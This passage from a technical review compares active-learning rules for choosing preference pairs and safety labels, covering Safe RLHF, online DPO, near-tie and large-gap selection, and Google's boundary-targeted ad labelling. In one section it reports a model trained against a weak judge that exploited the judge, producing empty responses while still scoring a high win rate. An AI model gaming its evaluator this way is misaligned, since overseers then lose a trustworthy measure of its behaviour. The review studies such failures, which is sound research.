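A clearer policy can settle disagreement among labellers by telling them where the limit is. A rule such as "Leave at least two seconds" turns a judgement into something close to a measurement, which brings labelling nearer to the case where active choice helps most. However, someone has to decide on the limit, and the wording will miss some situations. Changing the policy also makes some old safety labels wrong, mainly those for behaviours between the old limit and the new one. Comparisons do not refer to the limit, so they remain valid as long as the change moves only the limit and not the order of the behaviours. This is a practical reason to collect both safety labels and comparisons and to store them separately.

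The last option is to leave a band next to the threshold forbidden and stop asking about it. If safe behaviours are spread evenly over costs from −3 to 0, a band of 0.2 forbids 7% of them, and the hardest case outside it needs about 270 labels if judged on its own. A band of 0.5 forbids 17%, and the hardest case needs 43. The share of reward lost may be larger than these percentages, because the fastest acceptable driving tends to be right at the limit.

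The band can shrink as labels accumulate if conflicting answers come from slips, but it has to stay if people really disagree. Its width then depends on a decision about whose limit counts. Allowing only what all three people in the earlier example accept means a gap of at least 2.5 seconds, so the strictest person sets the limit. Adding labellers can only make that rule stricter. Ignoring the strictest 5% of labellers would stop the band from growing without end, but the system would then allow some behaviour that those people are known to consider unsafe.

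## Language-model experiments: preference pairs and safety classifiers

A language model can write candidate responses without hurting anyone, so the danger that limits queries on a physical robot mostly disappears. The main expense is paying people to judge the responses. Some experiments choose pairs of responses to compare, and others choose single items for a classifier that separates safe from unsafe. Only one experiment below, from Google, aims its queries at a safety boundary, and it does not compare this approach with generic uncertainty sampling. The experiments on pairs use rules based on near ties, large gaps or uncertainty, and none of these rules includes a safety threshold.

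### How Safe RLHF collects its labels

Safe RLHF adds a cost model to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on people's preferences. Dai and colleagues collect its labels in two stages. Crowdworkers first check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

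Each pair therefore takes four judgements. The separate rankings matter for a prompt such as "How to become a serial killer", where a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. With a single ranking, workers would have to decide for themselves how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

The harmlessness ranking, one of the four judgements, is sometimes unnecessary. If a worker labels one response safe and the other unsafe, the ranking follows from the labels, provided the worker is consistent. The ranking adds information only when both responses have the same label, and then it doesn't help to locate the threshold.

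Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of labelling and training, each time labelling responses from the model they were training. They chose their starting model, Alpaca-7B, partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. As training went on, the model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts, so from the second round researchers attacked it by hand to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. This search can find failures far past the threshold. It is still useful because it can expose unsafe behaviour that the cost model confidently scores as safe. A boundary-targeted rule would skip such behaviour, a problem that also came up in the simulations.

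The 14 categories also complicate the idea of a single boundary. A response may be clearly acceptable in 13 categories and borderline in one, such as privacy. Because the cost model reduces the categories to one number, a rule that queries responses with costs near zero could use all its queries on privacy and leave the limit for, say, medical advice vague. A designer could prevent this by reserving some queries for each category.

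The loss function in Safe RLHF bears on a failure described in the first section, where comparisons outweigh safety labels and push a safe response over the threshold. Pandit and colleagues count each safety label once per response. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues write down, every pair contributes one comparison term and two safety-label terms, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. In the toy case, every comparison between the two safe responses then comes with a safety label for the one whose cost is being fitted. The push and the pull balance where

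$$\sigma\big(-(c+0.9)\big)=\sigma(c),$$

which gives a cost of −0.45, well inside the safe region. Under that loss, comparing more responses per prompt does not cause the failure by itself, although an unusual mix of pairs could still move the zero.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) tested whether separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness are worth collecting. A model trained on them did better on both measures than one trained on a single overall preference. The first model was trained with Safe RLHF and the second with ordinary RLHF, so the training method may explain part of the improvement.

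### A test that random selection did not lose

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for active selection. The experiments use online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model to favour the preferred response in each pair, without a reward model. In the online version, the pairs come from the current model as it trains.

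For the harmlessness experiments, Oh and colleagues trained three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B) on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Other models acted as judges in place of people. Each run had 625 training steps with 64 pairs per step, and each labelled pair was used for four updates, so each run used about 10,000 labelled pairs. Both selection methods had the same budget.

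The score was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before DPO. These are the averages over three runs, with random selection first and active selection second:

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
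| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Active selection did better in six of the twelve settings, and random selection did better in the other six. With GPT-5-mini, the most capable of these judges, random selection did better in all three settings. Active selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when a program supplies the labels. If experts supplied them, three more minutes of computing per cycle might matter little, but active selection would still have to reduce the number of labels needed.

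The exception is runs that collapsed. A model trained on a weak judge can learn to exploit the judge's quirks while losing general ability. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, responses grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Over three runs with that judge and random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks (standard deviation 15.9). With active selection, it lost nothing. Oh and colleagues present this mainly as a weakness of Gemma-2B, but Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern with the DeBERTa judge, losing 11.5 points under random selection and 0.9 under active selection.

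### Why this was not a test of the boundary

The active method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\pi(y_m\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y_m\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its own response $y_m$ to prompt $x$. This measures how varied the responses are, which has little to do with doubt about their safety. "Write me a poem" would score highly. As written, the formula also favours long answers. If every word has a probability of 50%, an answer of 200 words scores 139 and one of 20 words scores 14.

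From those prompts the method takes the pairs with the largest margin. In DPO, the margin between two responses is

$$m=b\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $b$ is a constant. A large margin means that training has already moved the model strongly towards one of the two responses. In driving terms, the rule looks for the cautious drive and the reckless one, the opposite of a near tie, and it has no threshold either. At the first step the current model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and the rule has nothing to rank by.

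Selecting pairs with large margins may also explain the results. When the judge agrees with the model, DPO scales the update for a pair with margin $m$ by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 50% for a tie and about 2% for a margin of 4. If the judge usually agrees, active selection picks pairs that barely change the model. Smaller updates would protect a fragile model from collapse but also limit gains in its win rate. This matches the results with GPT-5-mini, where active selection preserved more benchmark accuracy on all three models but won less often. Oh and colleagues instead suggest that a pretrained model needs little steering and that its own responses are already informative enough for random selection to work, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

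The harmlessness scores are also weak evidence about safety. Harmlessness was only one of six criteria in the instructions to GPT-5-mini, alongside others such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Oh and colleagues describe Beaver-7B as a safety signal, but the version they list is the project's reward model. Safe RLHF trains that model on helpfulness rankings and uses a separate network as the cost model.

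The study shows that one elaborate rule failed to beat random selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which does not establish that boundary-targeted queries are ineffective.

### Near ties in recorded human choices

The near-tie rule from the theory section did better in its own tests, reported in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). These tests used the same Anthropic dataset, but with the human choices already recorded in it. A frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model turned each response into a list of numbers, and only a linear scoring layer on top learned from the labels. As before, the rule subtracts the estimated difference from the half-width of the confidence interval. It selected 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

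Zhao and Jun compared it with five alternatives. Three of them show what each half of the score contributes:

- D-optimal design, which reduces overall uncertainty about the weights, improved quickly at first and then stalled.
- Uncertainty sampling, which here means always querying the pair closest to an estimated tie, started slowly and had nearly caught up by the end.
- Random selection ignores both quantities.

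The combined rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five. Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to comparing targeting a dividing line with generic uncertainty sampling, and the result favored targeting. However, the line was the tie between two responses, not a safety threshold.

A second test checked whether the better scoring layer also chose better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses, the trained layer chose one, and two larger reward models judged the choice. The near-tie rule beat every alternative at all three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun express the improvement as a percentage of the baseline's own gain over picking a response at random. If a random pick scores 0, the baseline's choice 1.0 and the near-tie rule's choice 1.1, the improvement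 is 10%. This percentage can be large when the baseline has hardly learned anything, so it is a poor guide to how much better the responses are.

In both tests, each pair had one recorded answer, so repeating a query always returned the same label. The rule therefore could not average out a mistaken label on a near tie by asking again, which would be the natural remedy with live labellers.

In their synthetic test, uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other method, including random selection, because it concentrated on near ties. The test used 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty pairs had a clear winner, and the other forty were near ties that all differed along almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling learned about little except that direction and left wide confidence intervals on many of the easy pairs. Zhao and Jun's round-based design algorithm did best at both 10,048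 and 20,000 labels. Bryan and colleagues' misclassification rule similarly got stuck near the threshold.

### Large gaps instead of near ties

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about which pairs to choose. Their system collects responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight language models, which gives 435 possible pairs, and selects one pair for labelling. An ensemble predicts a reward for each response and an interval around it. A large language model replaces the human labeller and scores the two responses for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

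Suppose three responses have predicted rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, each with an interval of ±0.5. The chance that the first response beats the second could be anywhere from 29% to 75%, while the chance that it beats the third is between 88% and 98%. InfoMax, a rule from earlier work, picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain, which is the first and second responses. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, picks the pair with the highest possible chance of a clear win, which is the first and third. The other new rule, DRTS, samples two plausible sets of rewards and pairs the best response from one with the worst from the other.

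Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset, and separately trained a reward model. The figures below are gains over the starting model. The first column covers four benchmarks of general ability, and the second covers RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The researchers estimate that differences smaller than 0.008 in the first column or 0.02 in the second could be noise.

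| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with the new rules produced a better language model than training on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. DRTS beat random selection on all four benchmarks, though more than half of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. The reduction in pairs was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 to match one trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

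Counting labels also leaves out some of the computation involved. To compare so many rules, Melikidze and colleagues generated and scored all the responses in advance, and even normal use requires running 30 models on every prompt. Their method reduces the annotation needed, which is useful when people do the annotating.

### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment measured. Zhao and Jun scored their method on how well it predicted preferences, including near ties, so a method that resolved near ties had an advantage. Melikidze and colleagues wanted to train a better language model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so if both are good, the model learns to avoid a response it could usefully have imitated. Melikidze and colleagues found that the older rules had selected many such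 pairs.

This doesn't account for everything, because DeltaUCB also produced a better reward model than InfoMax, by 0.042. Label errors may be part of the reason. Judges are least reliable on near ties, and a full network trained on tens of thousands of pairs can fit their errors. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer, which averages over many labels and is much less able to memorise any one of them. Their test pairs also came from the same dataset as their training pairs, whereas RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

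Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps and gained nothing. But their candidates all came from one small model, so the best and worst may have been very similar, and they relied on the policy's own estimate of the gap. Melikidze and colleagues drew candidates from 30 models of very different ability. The studies also used "random selection" differently. Oh and colleagues sampled from the model's current responses, while Melikidze and colleagues sampled from the responses of many other models.

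The training method also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, random selection did much better, but only on large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best and needed fewer pairs.

The large-gap result is of limited use for learning a safety constraint. Pairs with a large gap may teach a model to behave well, but like the cautious and reckless drives, they do little to help locate the threshold. A project that needs both a well-behaved model and an accurate cost model might have to choose queries separately for each.

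### What the spread of an ensemble is worth

All the threshold rules in this field need a reliable estimate of the standard deviation. If an ensemble's estimate is half the true value, a nominal 95% interval contains the true cost only 68% of the time. Conservative enforcement may then allow an unsafe response that a boundary-targeted rule would never query, as with the fast drive on the wet road.

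Melikidze and colleagues build their ensemble by putting many small networks on top of one frozen language model, a common method that saves compute. All the small networks receive the same representation of each response as input. If that representation omits something important, such as whether a chemical procedure would work, every network is likely to miss it, and their agreement will make the ensemble's prediction seem more reliable than it is.

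Their results give only indirect evidence about the quality of the spread. InfoMax relies on the spread most heavily, but its reward model did not beat random selection's by more than the noise, and its language model was clearly worse. Either the spread was a poor measure of uncertainty or uncertainty was the wrong thing to select for. DeltaUCB and DRTS did well with the same ensemble, slightly outperforming a rule that had all 30 responses scored. This suggests that the ensemble's average predictions were good, since finding a very good and a very bad response depends mostly on them, but it doesn't show that the intervals were the right width.

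Zhao and Jun's synthetic test has a related limitation because it counts a pair as settled when the estimated difference exceeds its estimated uncertainty, even if the predicted winner is wrong. A method that underestimates its uncertainty could therefore score well.

One can check the ensemble's calibration by holding back a random sample of safety labels, grouping the responses by their predicted chance of being safe, and seeing whether people labeled about 90% of the responses in the 90% group as safe. The sample has to be random because labels chosen near the threshold would not show confident mistakes elsewhere. For boundary-targeted queries, this check would be more informative than a benchmark score.

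### Google's queries at the edge of an advertising policy

The experiment closest to boundary targeting concerns advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google selects ads for experts to label when it trains a classifier for content that breaks its policies, with clickbait as the running example. Errors have milder consequences here than in a car, but the boundary is explicit because every ad either breaks the policy or does not.

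The process runs in rounds:

1. A language model labels a large set of ads, using only a written description of clickbait and perhaps a few examples.
2. The system clusters the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign separately, then looks for places where a cluster of one kind overlaps a cluster of the other.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels.
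4. Experts label these ads. If there are too many, the system gives priority to pairs that cover more of the space.
5. Half the purpose of the new labels is testing, so the system splits them at random into a set for evaluation and a set for further training of the model.
6. The improved model starts the next round, until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving.

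These are boundary-targeted queries. The rule resembles choosing the queries closest to the threshold, but it uses clusters to avoid repeatedly choosing from the same stretch of boundary. It needs no confidence intervals, which avoids the calibration problem, but it finds the boundary of the *model's* current labels, which may be in the wrong place.

Krause and Chang tested the process on two tasks, one harder than the other, with two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model. The baseline models learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, around 95% of them benign. The others learned from about 400 expert-labelled ads on the easier task and 250 on the harder one. The score was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance:

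$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when harmful items are rare. A classifier that called every ad benign would match 95% of the labels in a typical set but have a kappa of zero.

| Task | Model size | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
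| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, and the larger one improved by 55% to 65%. About 40% of the selected ads broke the policy. If the model flags ads at that same rate, a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to roughly 69% agreement with the experts, and 0.56 to roughly 79%. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, so even the better model fell well short of them. Krause and Chang add that larger production models have needed up to 10,000 times less data, with the same or better quality.

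### Label quality and label selection

This result may not be due to selection alone, because the experiment also changed who labelled the ads. Experts labelled the selected ads and crowdworkers labelled the rest. On the selected ads, the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one. A model trained on the crowdworkers' labels was therefore learning a different boundary from the one used to test it, and more of those labels would not have corrected the difference.

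Krause and Chang partly acknowledge this. In their experience, experts have to agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8 before the method reliably outperforms crowdsourcing, though 0.78 was enough on the harder task. But they report no experiment in which experts labeled ads chosen some other way, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of ads.

A useful control would have experts label 400 ads chosen by generic uncertainty sampling, or 400 drawn at random in equal numbers from those the first model classified as clickbait and those it classified as benign. Purely random ads would not be useful, because fewer than 1% of ads in Google's traffic are clickbait. A random set of 400 would contain about four clickbait ads at most, compared with roughly 160 in the selected set. A second control would have the crowd label the selected ads. Together, the results would show whether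 good labels help everywhere or mainly at the boundary.

The mix of ads is a third difference. The crowd's set contained about 5,000 positive examples, 30 times as many as the experts' set, but these were only 5% of the crowd's data. A model trained on such data tends to classify nearly everything as benign. Giving the positive examples more weight in training might therefore achieve part of the gain without new labels.

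Another problem is that the test ads were selected in the same way as the training ads, close to the boundary between the model's own labels. A good score therefore shows that the classifier handles disputed cases better, but not how it performs on ordinary ads or whether it makes confident errors. Suppose a new style of clickbait appears and the first model labels every instance benign. None of these ads has a neighbour with the opposite label, so none goes to an expert, either for training or for testing. This is the wet-road problem from the driving example, except that here the evaluation would miss it too. Because violations are so rare, experts would need to label fewer ads to find such cases among user complaints than in a random sample.

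The test sets were also small, with about 250 ads for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. With 150 ads, a kappa has a standard error of about 0.08, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.38 is less certain than it looks. The rise from 0.36 to 0.56 is more certain.

The result is still useful to someone with a labelling budget. The experiment supports the conclusion that an organisation that can get a few hundred careful judgements from people who know the policy may not need to buy 100,000 careless ones, whether the result is due to the experts or to the selection rule.

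### What the labels cost

The headline figure of fewer than 500 labels covers only the training ads. Adding the evaluation ads brings the total to about 650 for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. If two experts rated each ad, they made about 1,300 and 800 judgements. The process would then be cheaper than 100,000 crowd labels if an expert judgement cost less than about 77 times as much as a crowd label on the easier task, or 125 times on the harder one. Most kinds of expertise would fall well within those limits, although the comparison leaves out the cost of running the first model over a very large set of ads.

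Only Google paid people for new labels on the items its selection rule chose. The other experiments that tested a selection rule used recorded choices, other models or simulated answers, so their label counts are estimates of how much human labeling a rule might save.

| Experiment | Labels | Labeller | Selection rule | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, harmlessness | About 10,000 comparisons per run | Reward models and GPT-5-mini | High-entropy prompts, then largest margin | Same number of random pairs | Ahead in 6 of 12 settings, at 20 times the time per cycle |
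| Zhao and Jun, Anthropic dialogues | Comparisons in batches of 50 | People, from an existing dataset | Near ties with wide intervals | Five other rules, including random | More accurate predictions of held-out choices |
| Zhao and Jun, synthetic pairs | 10,048 and 20,000 comparisons | Simulated | Round-based near-tie design | The same five rules | More pairs settled, by the model's own estimate |
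| Melikidze and colleagues, language model | 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons | A large language model | Large predicted gap | 60,000 random pairs | Higher average on four benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | About 40,000 comparisons | A large language model | Large predicted gap | Full dataset without active selection | Equal score with about a third fewer labels |
| Krause and Chang, easier task | About 650 ads, 400 of them for training | Pairs of experts | Neighbours with opposite labels | About 100,000 crowd labels | None for the smaller model; kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 for the larger |
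| Krause and Chang, harder task | About 400 ads, 250 of them for training | Pairs of experts | Neighbours with opposite labels | About 100,000 crowd labels | None for the smaller model; kappa from 0.23 to 0.38 for the larger |
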